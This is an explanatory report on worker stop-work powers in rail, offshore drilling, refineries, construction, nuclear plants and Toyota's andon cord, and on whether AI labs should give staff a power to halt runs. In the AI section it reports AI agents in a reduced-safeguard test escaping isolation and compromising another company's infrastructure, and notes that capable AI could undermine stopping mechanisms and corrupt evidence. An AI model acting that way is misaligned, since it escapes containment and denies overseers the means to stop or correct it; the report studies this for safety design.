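# Stop-work authority in high-hazard industries and as a model for AI labs

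## What a right to halt work is

A halt right is any formal power an employee has to make work stop. Workers on oil rigs, in refineries, on railways and on car assembly lines hold such powers, some from statute, some from a union contract, and many only from company policy. Whether engineers at AI companies should have a similar power is a newer question, and it is hard to discuss without knowing what the industrial powers allow.

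A recent American case illustrates most elements of a right to halt work. On 3 May 2024 a yardman at Union Pacific's rail yard in North Little Rock, Arkansas, saw lightning nearby and called a safety stand-down, a pause in work until a hazard passes. According to the railroad union SMART-TD, he showed managers weather data on how close the lightning was, cited federal safety guidance and refused to return to work until the storm had moved off. *OSHA Orders Railroad to Reinstate Fired Worker* (gHale, 2026) reported that the railroad removed him from service within minutes, charged him with insubordination and dismissed him on 30 May. In June 2026 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, found that the firing broke the Federal Railroad Safety Act and ordered the company to pay at least $304,869 plus attorney's fees. Union Pacific disputes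 the order and has asked for a hearing before an administrative law judge, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Finds Railroad Retaliated Over Lightning Concerns* (2026).

Within a few minutes, the yardman had told managers about a hazard, declined to work in it, and called a pause in the work around him. Lawyers and safety managers have a separate name for each act, and the protection varies from one to another.

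### The kinds of halt right

The right to refuse is the narrowest form. It lets a worker personally decline a dangerous task, but colleagues can carry on, and management can give the job to someone else unless a statute or contract forbids it. The Government of Ontario's *The right to refuse work* describes a fairly generous version, in which workers may refuse work they believe endangers them or someone else, and must report the refusal to a supervisor or the employer. American federal rules protect fewer refusals. As the United Steelworkers' *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022) explains, OSHA's regulations protect a refusal only where the danger is imminent, which roughly means that the condition could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously harm someone soon.

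Stop-work authority goes further, because it lets a worker halt other people's work too. Under the definition in *Stop-work authority*, an article in the trade magazine Safety+Health, any employee at any level may halt a job or task when a hazardous situation appears imminent. The article recommends that the policy also cover contractors and visitors. The usual sequence is to stop, discuss the reason, notify a supervisor, correct the problem and resume. IMCA's *Crew member stopped unsafe cargo operations* (2021), a safety notice from a marine contractors' association, gives a clear example. A ship's second officer noticed a third party lifting a metal box aboard with a wire set that had no colour code. The box also had no valid certification marks. The officer stopped the lift and asked the client's lifting supervisor for proof that the gear was sound. The supervisor provided none, and the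 box stayed on the quay. If the officer had only refused to take part, the box would presumably have come aboard anyway.

In most American workplaces, stop-work authority comes from company policy or union bargaining. Federal regulations (eCFR) do require offshore operators to include it in their safety programmes, so the United Steelworkers' 2022 statement that no law mandates it was too broad.

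An andon cord is a cord or button with which an assembly worker signals a problem. According to Toyota UK, pulling it first alerts a team leader, and the line stops only if the team leader cannot resolve the problem within a set period. The company gave this explanation after a reader pointed out that Toyota's Kentucky plant described the system differently from Toyota UK's *Andon*. The opening of *Andon*, like popular accounts, gives the impression that a single pull stops the whole factory.

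Some operators also have a duty to shut a plant down. OSHA's standard for sites with large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals requires the employer to write down the conditions that call for an emergency shutdown and assign responsibility for the shutdown to qualified operators. California's 2017 refinery rule goes further by allowing the qualified operator in charge of a process unit to shut it down, partly or completely, without asking refinery management. Other employees, including contractors, may recommend a shutdown to that operator.

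The more dangerous it is to stop an operation, the fewer people have the power to stop it. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of who may halt dangerous technology and on what evidence, compares a process plant with an escalator. Anyone present may press the red button on an escalator, because the hazard is obvious and stopping is generally safe. In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can cause the release it was supposed to prevent, so trained people have to shut the process down in the right order. Even the United Steelworkers, who want the strongest stop-work rules they can get, include this limit in their model procedure. A worker who sees serious danger in a particular job stops it, but a worker worried about a whole facility operation recommends to a supervisor that it stop.

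Many company policies describe stop-work authority as a duty as well as a right. The United Steelworkers want that language kept out of contracts. The union worries that after an accident, the employer will cite the policy to blame workers who did not stop work.

| Kind | Who acts | Whose work stops | For how long | Who decides on restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to refuse | The worker assigned the task | That worker's own | Until someone has investigated the danger and, if necessary, removed it | The employer at first; an arbitrator under some union contracts |
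| Stop-work authority | Any employee, often contractors and visitors too | Everyone's on the task or operation | Until people on site have checked the hazard and dealt with it, sometimes within minutes | Usually management; affected workers by consensus under some contracts; offshore, one named person |
| Andon cord | The assembly worker who spots a problem | The line's, if nobody solves the problem in time | Until the team has fixed the problem | Usually the team leader who answers the call |
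| Operator's shutdown duty | The qualified operator in charge of the unit | The unit's, in part or completely | Until the unit is safe to start again | Management, with qualified staff carrying out the restart |

Restart authority, shown in the last column, is the power to decide that stopped work may resume. It matters because a stop is only a request if a manager can order everyone back a minute later, yet it seldom belongs to the person who stopped the work. On US offshore facilities, a named individual holds ultimate work authority, the final say on safety. Under the federal rule reproduced in FindLaw's *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?*, work resumes when that individual determines that the imminent danger does not exist or has passed. The rule also requires a written record of the decision as soon as practicable. A union contract at Chevron Phillips Chemical, which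 the United Steelworkers quote, instead requires consensus among the affected personnel. Under a steel industry contract with Cleveland-Cliffs, the union can take a disagreement directly to an arbitrator, and the worker stays off the job in the meantime.

Any of these powers can fail in two ways. One is a false stop, a halt with no real hazard behind it. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca, a witness from the offshore drilling industry described a crane operator who halted a lift because the load did not look right against the manifest. The crew measured again and found the load slightly heavier than listed, but well within the crane's capacity. By a strict count this was a false stop, or close to one, and the company commended the operator for halting the lift.

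In a missed stop, by contrast, someone could have halted a hazard but nobody did. Perez recounts one from a Massachusetts subway station in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator and became caught in the steps, his shirt tightening around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, riders went past without pressing the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. Everyone there had the authority to stop the escalator, so a rule granting it could not have removed whatever held them back.

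### Halting, reporting and approving

Whistleblowing means telling someone, such as a manager, a regulator or the press, about a danger or a wrong. Work continues while the person who received the warning decides what to do. Under a right to halt, work stops first and people argue about it afterwards. California's refinery rule covers both in adjoining clauses, with reporting when an employee recommends a shutdown and halting when the operator carries one out.

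American law blurs the line between a right to halt work and whistleblower protection in cases of retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion or other punishment for refusing, stopping or reporting. OSHA handled the yardman's case through its whistleblower programme, which enforces 25 statutes. According to SMART-TD's account of the findings, the agency counted both the warning to managers and the refusal to return as protected activity. So a worker who stops a job may end up relying on a whistleblower's protection. But that protection does not include the power to halt work, so an engineer who has only whistleblower protection can report a dangerous computer run to anyone the law allows but cannot stop it.

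AI companies have release gates, which somewhat resemble a halt right. At a release gate, a committee or officer can delay or block a model's release. But the company schedules the gate in advance, senior people make the decision, and by then the training and much of the testing are over. A halt right lets whoever notices a problem stop the work at any time. This matters when something goes wrong in the middle of a test, because the harm may be done before any committee is due to meet.

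A government order is different again. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Perez rightly treats this as a stop, but the power to order it belonged to the state, and no employee could have invoked it.

### Where the powers came from

The oldest ancestor of the andon cord is a power loom that the Japanese inventor Sakichi Toyoda built in the 1890s, which halted itself when the weft thread broke or ran out. Toyota's *The Inventions and Ideas of Sakichi Toyoda* explains that a loom that kept running after a break produced damaged fabric, and that looms that stopped themselves let one operator mind several at once. The car company that grew out of the family business applied the same principle, which it calls jidoka, to its production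 lines, where either the machine or the worker can stop the work. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026) traces Toyota's first andon to an engine machining line, probably during the 1950s, and finds that it may have had a button instead of a cord. A book from 1931 describes workers at Ford's River Rouge complex already stopping the conveyor with an overhead cord, which, by that account, any of them was free to pull and expected to.

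The legal powers grew out of concern for workers' physical safety. The US Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970, and OSHA later based a limited right to refuse work on the act's ban on discriminating against workers who exercise their safety rights. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013) added offshore requirements on stop-work authority and ultimate work authority. The andon cord has a separate origin, which explains why a worker can pull it over a badly fitted part without claiming that anybody is in danger.

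### Why anyone would want this at an AI company

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable AI models. They produce a model through a training run, a computation lasting days to months in which software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its performance. Staff then test the model's abilities or behaviour in evaluation runs, often giving it tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and fewer safeguards than the public version has, to see the most it can do. The leading developers also publish safety frameworks, which are policies on which model capabilities call for which safeguards or pauses. Perez compared several frameworks and found that none provides for halting a model already running.

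The argument for giving AI staff a right to halt work is adapted from the one used for drilling rigs and rail yards. Engineers and researchers read a run's logs and transcripts, so they may notice something alarming before anyone senior does. Their managers are responsible for launch dates and for keeping up with competitors, so they have commercial reasons to let the run continue. According to the argument, if staff who see a danger must first persuade these managers, the run will be stopped late or not at all.

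How well stop-work authority suits an AI lab depends on whether its staff are the first to see a hazard. In July 2026 OpenAI ran an internal test of its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. By Perez's account, some 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate and broke out onto the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A right to halt work would have helped only if someone at OpenAI had been watching and had understood what was happening, and the four-day gap suggests that nobody had understood. Perez adds that a capable AI system can work against the mechanisms for stopping it and corrupt the evidence a person would use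 to decide whether to stop it, a difficulty with no real counterpart on a rig.

Stopping a system requires the technical means to interrupt it as well as the authority to do so. Perez had two language models independently code about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, the obstacle for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal or institutional: somebody could have intervened, but nobody had clear authority to. For physical harms and for systems that act on their own, the technical means were mostly missing. The incidents happened outside laboratories, so they are only weak evidence about training and evaluation runs, but they suggest that a new formal right to halt a run would do little where no one has built a reliable way to interrupt it.

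The right to refuse work transfers badly to AI labs. A crane operator who refuses to work stops the lift, but a training run continues whether or not a particular engineer approves of it, so one person's refusal may stop nothing. The engineer is also usually not the one in danger. People who want AI staff to be able to interrupt a run are therefore asking for something closer to stop-work authority, or to a refinery operator's power to shut down a unit without first asking management.

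## Who may order a stop on rigs, refineries, building sites and nuclear plants

Some of the most detailed stop-work rules in American law apply to the outer continental shelf, the offshore seabed that the federal government leases to oil and gas companies. Two short sections of the federal code, 30 CFR 250.1930 and 250.1931, specify who may stop work, what they may stop, who must obey and who may restart the job. The rules for refineries, building sites and nuclear plants cover some of these points and leave the rest to the employer.

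### Offshore oil and gas

Offshore, "all personnel" may order a stop. eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* defines personnel as the operator's own employees and contracted workers, with no minimum rank or experience. The definition makes no exception for cooks and cleaners, even though the same rules exempt domestic contractors from the checks an operator must run on other contractors. When a commenter questioned whether a companion provision on reporting hazards should cover such people, the regulator replied that someone with housekeeping or janitorial duties can also witness an unsafe act (final rule, Federal Register, 2013).

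Section 250.1930 lets all of these people decline a task or stop the work. The section describes this as a responsibility as well as an authority, the kind of language the United Steelworkers try to keep out of contracts.

The trigger is an "imminent risk or danger", meaning any condition, activity or practice that "could reasonably be expected to cause" death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Despite the word "imminent", the definition doesn't specify how soon the harm must be expected. Read literally, it covers a corroded fitting that will probably fail next month, though few workers would call that imminent. It also lets a worker stop a job that threatens only the sea around the platform.

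Several commenters argued that the power to stop work should apply only where the danger was significant as well as imminent, because most offshore work is dangerous to some degree. The regulator refused because it thought significance too difficult to quantify. But it added that operators could decide which activities and risks their stop-work programmes needed to address, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that covers any condition.

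Anyone told to stop must comply immediately. A driller, for example, cannot first demand proof from the deckhand who shouted. The person in charge of the job must then make sure that it stops "in an orderly and safe manner". Letting the supervisor decide how to stop is sensible on a rig, where walking away from an open well could be worse than carrying on for another ten minutes.

Only the person with ultimate work authority can let the job resume. Section 250.1931 requires the operator to designate this person and make sure everybody aboard knows who it is, including when the responsibility passes to someone else. If a drilling rig is attached to a platform, or several facilities work close together on one operation, one person must hold the authority over all of them. In an emergency, that person may take whatever action he or she judges most effective.

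One commenter argued that the task's immediate supervisor could better judge when to restart it. The regulator disagreed because the holder of ultimate work authority is responsible for the safety of the whole facility. It also rejected a request to let that person stay ashore or on another platform when a day crew visits an unmanned facility.

BOEMRE, the agency that then regulated offshore drilling, explained why it wanted one named decision-maker in an earlier document, the *Draft Regulatory Impact Analysis for RIN 1010 AD73, Proposed Rule* (2011). It warned that confusion about lines of authority can delay decisions in an emergency such as the Deepwater Horizon blowout. The agency considered requiring the oil company's own representative, known as the "company man", to be on site at all times and to hold the authority. It decided that this would cost too much and would interfere with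 operators' contracts with their service providers.

Under federal law, the worker who called the stop has no formal part in the restart. The written record of the decision does not have to give reasons, and the crew does not have to agree. The consensus clause in the Chevron Phillips contract is considerably stronger on this point.

To make sure workers know about the power, the rule requires a standard statement on stop-work procedures in every job safety analysis, a written run-through of the steps and hazards that the supervisor leads before a job and everyone taking part must sign. New arrivals learn the procedures during orientation, and every safety-focused meeting must review them. The operator keeps the training records for two years. Auditors examine the whole safety programme every three years, and if it falls short, the regulator can fine the operator or begin proceedings to disqualify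 it.

BOEMRE acknowledged that most if not all operators already gave their workers stop-work authority, but said companies did not always communicate the policy clearly and repeatedly. In three investigations of incidents in 2010, BOEMRE found that failure to use the authority was a key contributing cause. One worker died in those incidents and two were seriously injured. Some commenters argued that the programme should stay voluntary rather than become a legal requirement, because workers in past accidents had hesitated to stop the job for fear of reprisals.

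The regulator replied in the Federal Register that a mandatory programme was necessary to promote safety and to make everyone aware of their responsibility. This hardly addresses the point about reprisals. The rule requires operators to grant the power "without fear of reprisal", but neither section gives a remedy to a worker whose foreman retaliates anyway.

The regulator put the average cost of the final rule at about $17 million a year across all active offshore operators. That figure covers the whole rule, including audits and job safety analyses, and the cost of stop-work authority isn't listed separately. The draft analysis, which put the cost of the original proposal at $26.9 million, suggests that the stop-work share was small. In that draft, the regulator allowed half an hour of training per worker per year for stop-work authority and three other topics combined, or roughly $2.7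 million for about 63,000 workers at $86 an hour. For paperwork, it assumed 26 written restart decisions a year, at eight hours each. Twenty-six seems very few for a workforce of that size and was probably a placeholder.

The draft left out the cost of the stops themselves. The agency treated a halt for a real hazard as part of normal operations and said it had no method for estimating how often false stops would happen or what they would cost. If the final estimate followed the same approach, the $17 million covers training, audits and records, and is a poor guide to the cost of idle rigs.

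### Refineries

A refinery holds material that is hot, under pressure or reacting. Suppose cooling water carries away the heat from a reaction in a vessel. Cutting all power at once stops the cooling pumps, but the chemicals in the vessel keep reacting. The temperature and pressure rise, and the vessel may rupture or vent its contents. Closing the wrong valve can have a similar effect. Perez calls the safer alternative a sequenced shutdown, in which the plant shuts down in an order that engineers worked out in advance.

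Several layers of protection carry out the sequence. An operator responds to an alarm. If that fails, an automatic system of sensors and valves brings the process to a defined safe state once a measurement crosses a threshold. Companies commonly design this system so that a loss of power or signal has the same effect. Relief valves and physical containment back up the automatic system. These layers can also fail. In 2017 investigators found malware at a Saudi petrochemical plant that was designed to reprogram the safety controllers, and they discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

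Under federal law, a court that orders people out of an imminently dangerous workplace must allow those needed for a safe shutdown to stay. Only a court can issue such an order, so a federal safety inspector who finds an imminent danger in a refinery cannot close it. The Secretary of Labor has to petition a judge. On an oil platform, by contrast, even a contracted cook can order work to stop.

Federal law has given ordinary refinery employees little more than the right to refuse dangerous work, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Whirlpool v. Marshall*. California went further after the Chevron Richmond fire of 2012. Its refinery rule, 8 CCR 5189.1, covers the state's 11 refineries and requires each employer to adopt "Effective Stop Work procedures". Under the text published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, any employee, including a contractor's, may refuse a task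 that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm. Most employees can still only recommend shutting down a whole unit, but the qualified operator can order it.

Despite their name, these procedures let a pipefitter refuse work and recommend a shutdown, but not halt a colleague's work. Recommending or ordering a shutdown requires only "a process safety hazard", not imminent danger to anyone, so an operator who sees pressure moving the wrong way can act before anyone is close to being hurt.

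The employer has considerable influence over who can order a stop, because it writes the requirements for becoming a qualified operator and tests whether people meet them. In some situations, though, the rule encourages the employer to stop. Before letting employees go near a leak, the employer must isolate the leaking equipment, shut down and depressurise the process, or have defined conditions for handling the leak that are at least as safe as those two options.

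The stop-work provisions do not oblige the operator to follow a recommendation, or even to answer it. The employer must document every recommendation and every shutdown, so ignored recommendations are still on record. By contrast, the employer must reply in writing within 30 days to a written hazard report, which employees can submit anonymously.

Restarting takes longer than it does offshore. After a partial or unplanned shutdown, the employer must carry out a safety review before putting hazardous material back into the process. The review confirms that repairs meet the design specifications, the equipment works, procedures are adequate and affected staff are trained. Operating or maintenance employees who know the process must take part, and one person who currently works in the unit serves as the employee representative but has no veto under the rule.

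The Western States Petroleum Association sued over the rule in 2019, and in a 2024 settlement state agencies agreed to propose amendments. Under these amendments, according to the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *Refinery and chemical plants* (2026), an employer could satisfy its duty to involve workers in safety activities by giving advance notice and considering their input. Unions would lose their right to select the workers' representatives directly. The amendments the committee describes do not alter the shutdown powers.

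The United Steelworkers nevertheless sponsored a bill, SB 966, to write the existing worker participation provisions, including stop-work procedures, into statute so that the regulator could not later remove them. CalMatters lists the bill as moved to the inactive file on 31 August 2026. California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* shows a public hearing in January 2026 on the amendments to the workplace rule, but no effective date. LAist reported in August that the California Environmental Protection Agency had finalised amendments to a separate set of refinery safety rules, but the 2017 stop-work wording in the workplace rule appears to remain in force.

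### Building sites

Construction has no general federal counterpart to the offshore rule. A worker's power to stop other people's work comes mostly from company policies and the contracts between companies on a site. Those contracts matter because the person who sees a hazard and the person in danger often work for different firms. Furst (2022), in *The ‘stop work authority’ approach*, notes that one subcontractor's employee may assume they cannot stop another subcontractor's worker, even one at risk of injury.

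An electrician on a building site may see a roofer from another firm working near an edge without a harness. Even if the electrician's employer has a stop-work policy, it does not bind the roofing company. The electrician has authority to stop the roofer only if the general contractor has a policy for the whole site and each subcontract requires the subcontractor to follow it.

With that in place, the usual steps can cross from one company to another. The electrician calls the stop and tells a foreman, who notifies the general contractor's site superintendent. The superintendent and the roofing foreman investigate the hazard together. The roofing company then supplies the harness, because it controls its own crew and equipment, and the superintendent lets the work resume. If the policy assigns any of these steps to "the supervisor", two or three people could each reasonably think it means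 someone else.

Contracts also determine who pays for the delay, which affects how welcome a stop is. Federal construction contracts have long included a standard accident-prevention clause that lets the government's contracting officer halt all or part of the work if the contractor fails to correct a danger promptly. The contractor gets no extra money or time for such a stop, so it has a strong reason to fix hazards early. The clause gives this power to the client and does not extend it to workers.

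Cranes are an exception to the reliance on company policy. Under the federal construction rules in 29 CFR 1926.1417 to 1926.1419, a crane operator with a safety concern may stop and refuse to handle loads until a qualified person determines that it is safe to continue. Anyone who becomes aware of a safety problem must alert the operator or the signal person by giving the stop or danger signal. The operator must obey a stop signal from anyone, including an apprentice on the first day of the job, regardless of the terms of the subcontracts.

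This works because the signal is simple and leaving the load where it is usually does no harm. Such a rule is harder to apply to other site work. A half-finished concrete pour or an unbraced wall may be more dangerous if everyone stops work, and the people who know how to leave it safe may all work for one subcontractor. Furst recommends that management make sure all workers understand which situations require them to act, but that is a lot to teach on a site with many trades.

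### Nuclear plants and nuclear sites

At a commercial reactor, only a handful of people in the control room have the authority to order a stop. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has been rewriting its rules since a presidential order of May 2025. The rules in force at that time allowed only people with an individual NRC licence, or trainees under their supervision, to work the reactor's controls. A maintenance worker who noticed something wrong would have to alert the control room.

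Those operators have a duty, as well as permission, to shut the reactor down. The industry standard ANSI N18.7 and its successor ANS-3.2, which the NRC endorses, make the operator responsible for shutting down the reactor when he or she judges its safety to be in jeopardy. The duty also applies when readings pass the limits for automatic shutdown but the automatic system has not acted. The operator does not need a manager's consent. After an unplanned shutdown, staff must establish the cause and determine that operation can proceed safely before the reactor returns to power.

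The NRC's rules also allowed a plant to depart from its licence conditions in an emergency, under 10 CFR 50.54(x), if public safety required immediate action and no permitted action would obviously be adequate. A licensed senior operator, at minimum, had to approve the departure. This power resembles the emergency power of the person with ultimate work authority on a rig, except that the senior operator has passed a government examination.

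When a reactor is shut down, control rods drop into the core and end the chain reaction within seconds. But the fuel keeps producing heat from radioactive decay, at first around 6 or 7 per cent of full power, which is enough to melt the fuel if it isn't cooled. Operators have to keep looking after the reactor for a long time after stopping it, which is one reason to leave the decision to stop it to people who know how to manage it afterwards.

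The Energy Department's worker safety rule, 10 CFR 851.20, protects employees of the contractors who run its nuclear sites, such as weapons laboratories and waste clean-up projects. These workers may decline a task if they reasonably believe that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical harm and that there is too little time to use the normal channels. They may also stop work when they discover that employees are exposed to imminently dangerous conditions or other serious hazards.

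The rule adds that workers must use the stop-work power in a "justifiable and responsible manner" and follow their employer's approved procedures. Those procedures, rather than the section itself, determine who may restart the work. People with similar jobs can therefore have quite different powers at a commercial reactor and at a federal laboratory, because the commercial rule is mainly about controlling the reactor and the federal laboratory rule is about protecting workers.

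An engineer may object to something that an operator could not see on a control panel, such as a suspected error in the calculations behind a licence. The NRC has had a slower route for such disagreements among its own staff, the differing professional opinions process. An employee who cannot resolve a technical disagreement informally submits the objection in writing. A panel of specialists, including one chosen from names the employee proposes, reviews it, and a senior manager then decides. The employee can appeal to a higher official.

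The process takes months, and filing an opinion does not stop anything in the meantime. In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used it to argue that new earthquake data put the plant outside the terms of its licence. Peck wanted the reactors shut down until their owner had shown that the equipment could withstand the stronger shaking. The NRC rejected the opinion in 2014 and then the appeal, and did not order the plant to close while it considered them. The process let Peck report his concern and get a serious hearing, but it gave him no right to halt the reactors.

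### Power for everyone or for the qualified few

The best argument for restricting the power to order a stop is that a stop can do harm when the person ordering it does not know what the machinery is holding back. Perez describes an example from Quebec in July 2013, when a locomotive caught fire while its oil train was parked on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic. Firefighters reasonably shut off the locomotive's fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. That left no engine running to supply the air brakes, and the driver had set too few hand brakes to hold the train without them. The train rolled into the town and killed 47 people.

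But experts miss things too. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded during a chemical release. The operators attributed the pressure to a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes, and four workers died. Experience may have made the mistake easier by giving them a ready explanation. If only qualified people can initiate a stop, nobody else can do so when they make an error like this.

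A compromise is to let anyone raise the alarm and have a trained person decide how to respond. Perez explains that the passenger alarm on London Underground trains applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, the alarm only warns the driver, who chooses whether to stop immediately or continue to the next station so that passengers can get off safely.

Raising an alarm can go wrong if the person who raises it hears nothing back. At Holland Park station in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. It worked as designed, but they saw no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. California's refinery rule has a similar weakness, because an employee can recommend a shutdown and never find out whether the operator considered it.

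The offshore rule handles this better because anyone can call the stop and everyone must obey, but the person in charge carries it out. That arrangement seems the most promising for AI agents because, as Perez points out, a halted agent may have scheduled tasks and sent instructions that will still take effect, and someone has to find and cancel each one. An ordinary training run should be easier to interrupt, since developers save copies of the model as it trains and can usually resume from the latest one. The case for letting only a few qualified people order a stop is therefore much weaker there than in a refinery.

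## How the andon cord stops a production line

Pulling the andon cord on a car assembly line calls a team leader first, partly because stopping the line can leave hundreds of people idle, although it rarely endangers anyone.

### From the pull to the restart

At Toyota's British plant in Burnaston, a worker who notices a problem, such as a crooked seat bolt, pulls a cord that runs the length of the line. According to Toyota UK, pulling the cord plays a sound, flashes a light and shows the workstation's number on a signboard, so the team leader can go straight there.

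After a worker pulls the cord, the line keeps moving to a "fixed position", the end of the current work cycle, and stops there unless somebody has solved the problem. Lean Blog (2026), drawing on a handbook by Liker and Meier, puts the delay at roughly 5 to 30 seconds. It also describes an early Toyota version with a button, in which a yellow light turned red when the time ran out.

In a 1992 booklet, Toyota gives two reasons for the delay before the line stops (Lean Blog, *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line*, 2026). The delay gives the supervisor a chance to solve the problem, and it keeps the stations synchronized when the line does stop. An immediate stop would interrupt dozens of other workers partway through a job, and some might forget where they had left off.

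Accounts differ slightly on who makes the final decision to stop the line. Some of the best come from NUMMI, a car plant that Toyota and General Motors opened in Fremont, California, in 1984. Adler (1992) interviewed managers and workers there for *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'*. Gary Convis, the vice president for manufacturing, told him that a pull would stop the line unless somebody pulled the cord again before the next car arrived. The team leader made that second pull if the problem was quick to solve or could wait for repair off the line. John Shook, who helped Toyota train the plant's American staff, wrote in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Change a Culture* that the line stops only once the team leader decides to let it.

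On Convis's description, if a worker pulls the cord while the team leader is busy elsewhere, the line stops by itself. The worker doesn't need anyone's agreement, and managers who want the line to keep running have to provide someone to answer the call.

Another pull of the cord restarted the line at NUMMI. Baudin (2013), in *Stop ropes and Andons at Ford's River Rouge Plant in 1931*, quotes a description of a more elaborate routine at Ford, where an operator sounded a siren before restarting the conveyor and recorded where the trouble was and how long the stop lasted.

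After straightening the bolt, Toyota's staff find out why it went in crooked by using the "five whys", which means asking why repeatedly until they reach the root cause. The bolt may be crooked because the hole is rough, the hole may be rough because a drill bit is worn, and the bit may be worn because nobody scheduled a replacement. At NUMMI all workers learned a six-step method: defining a problem, analysing it, listing possible solutions, choosing one, trying it and checking the result. One team in the department that pressed body panels was analysing two or three hundred cases of press downtime.

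Workers do not stop the line to make improvements. At Toyota's truck plant in San Antonio, they make them when the line is already down, or on paid overtime after their shift, according to Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026).

### Takt time and buffers

Takt time is the working time available in a day divided by the number of vehicles customers want that day. Flinchbaugh's Massachusetts Institute of Technology teaching case, *Use of a Queueing Model to Design a Lean System*, describes a plant with two eight-hour shifts and a demand of 480 vehicles a day, which gives a takt time of 120 seconds. The plant's conveyor runs faster, at one vehicle every 103 seconds, and would turn out about 559 a day if it never stopped. The conveyor can therefore be stopped for roughly one minute in seven and the plant will still meet demand.

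Adler uses "takt time" more loosely, to mean the number of seconds between cars coming off the line. As sales of NUMMI's cars fell during 1987, the plant lengthened its takt time from 54 seconds to 78.

Takt time also limits how long each worker has for a job. At NUMMI the norm was about 57 seconds of work in every 60. When GM ran the Fremont plant alone, the official standard was about 45 seconds, and *Teams at NUMMI* (Adler, 1996) reports that 35 was not uncommon. A GM worker who dropped a bolt could probably pick it up and still finish on time, but a NUMMI worker had only about three seconds to spare and would quickly need help.

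Buffers, which are short queues of unfinished cars between sections of the line, keep one section's stop from spreading. Flinchbaugh's plant has six sections of about 33 workstations each, with room for 15 vehicles between each section and the next. If a section stops, a full buffer can supply the next section for nearly 26 minutes. The section before the stopped one can keep working until the buffer between them is full.

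An empty buffer takes a long time to refill. Flinchbaugh has the earlier section run about 3 per cent faster than the later one, which adds only one vehicle to the queue about every 57 minutes. Refilling all 15 places this way would take more than 14 hours. A two-shift day helps because staff can refill the buffers between shifts.

In the model, workers complete 550 jobs for every signal that ends in a stop, a figure from Toyota's data. The figure appears to describe a single workstation. If so, a section with 33 stations would stop about once every 17 vehicles, or every half hour. The buffers could easily absorb short stops at that rate.

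Toyota tries to keep buffers of spare stock small, because they cost money and let faulty parts pile up before anyone notices them. NUMMI kept so little stock that small disturbances could stop the whole line, and Adler found that this put workers under considerable pressure. Workers are presumably more reluctant to pull the cord when doing so would idle more of their colleagues.

### When a stop pays for itself

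In a hypothetical eight-hour shift, workers pull the cord 1,000 times, and 5 per cent of the pulls stop the line for 30 seconds each. The line stops 50 times and loses 25 minutes, about 5 per cent of the shift. At one car a minute, the plant builds 455 cars instead of 480.

If more than 25 of those 480 cars would otherwise have left the line with a defect, stopping gives the plant more good cars, even before counting the cost of repairs. With 1,000 pulls in a shift, that seems very likely. Li and Blumenfeld (2005), in *Analysis of Andon Type Transfer Production Lines*, similarly used mathematical models they developed at GM to show that when repairs are short, stopping the line to fix defects is the better way to get a high output of good products.

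The benefit of stopping depends heavily on how long each repair takes. If each of the 50 stops lasted five minutes, the plant would lose 250 cars, so stopping would increase the number of good cars only if more than half of the 480 would otherwise have been defective.

The same example can give a break-even price for a defect:

*Cost of a missed defect = (share of pulls that stop the line × minutes per stop × cost of a lost minute) ÷ share of pulls that catch a real defect*

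Suppose a lost minute costs $10,000 and every pull catches a defect that would otherwise have gone down the line. The stops pay for themselves if a missed defect costs more than $250 on average. If only one pull in five catches such a defect, the threshold rises to $1,250. The formula doesn't depend on the number of pulls, so even frequent pulls can save money as long as few lead to long stops and enough catch defects. The formula leaves out the wages of the team leaders who answer the pulls.

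A small defect can become expensive to fix once other parts cover it. *NUMMI* (Unangst, 2018) quotes a speaker on the radio programme This American Life who was impressed to see a line stop for a badly fitted bolt. Workers immediately cleaned out the hole and put the bolt back in. Fixing it later would have meant removing the trim, which might well have been damaged during refitting. According to the programme, hundreds of misassembled cars stood in the lots outside GM's plants.

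Putting off repairs may not avoid a stoppage. In July 2024 Carlos Tavares, then chief executive of the carmaker Stellantis, told analysts that too many of its American vehicles needed repair after assembly. He said that when the backlog became bad enough, the company had to stop the main plant to clear it.

### NUMMI

GM closed its Fremont plant in 1982, when about a quarter of the workers were absent on a typical day and the plant's quality and productivity were among the worst in the company. About 85 per cent of the workers NUMMI hired had worked there under GM. According to This American Life, GM's most important rule had been never to stop the line, because managers expected workers to stop it whenever they wanted a break.

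Shook recalls GM staff asking whether Toyota really meant to give these workers the right to stop the line. Toyota replied that it meant to oblige them to stop it whenever they found a problem. In return, the company promised that a team leader would come to help within the worker's job cycle of about a minute. To make that possible, NUMMI had one team leader for every five to seven workers.

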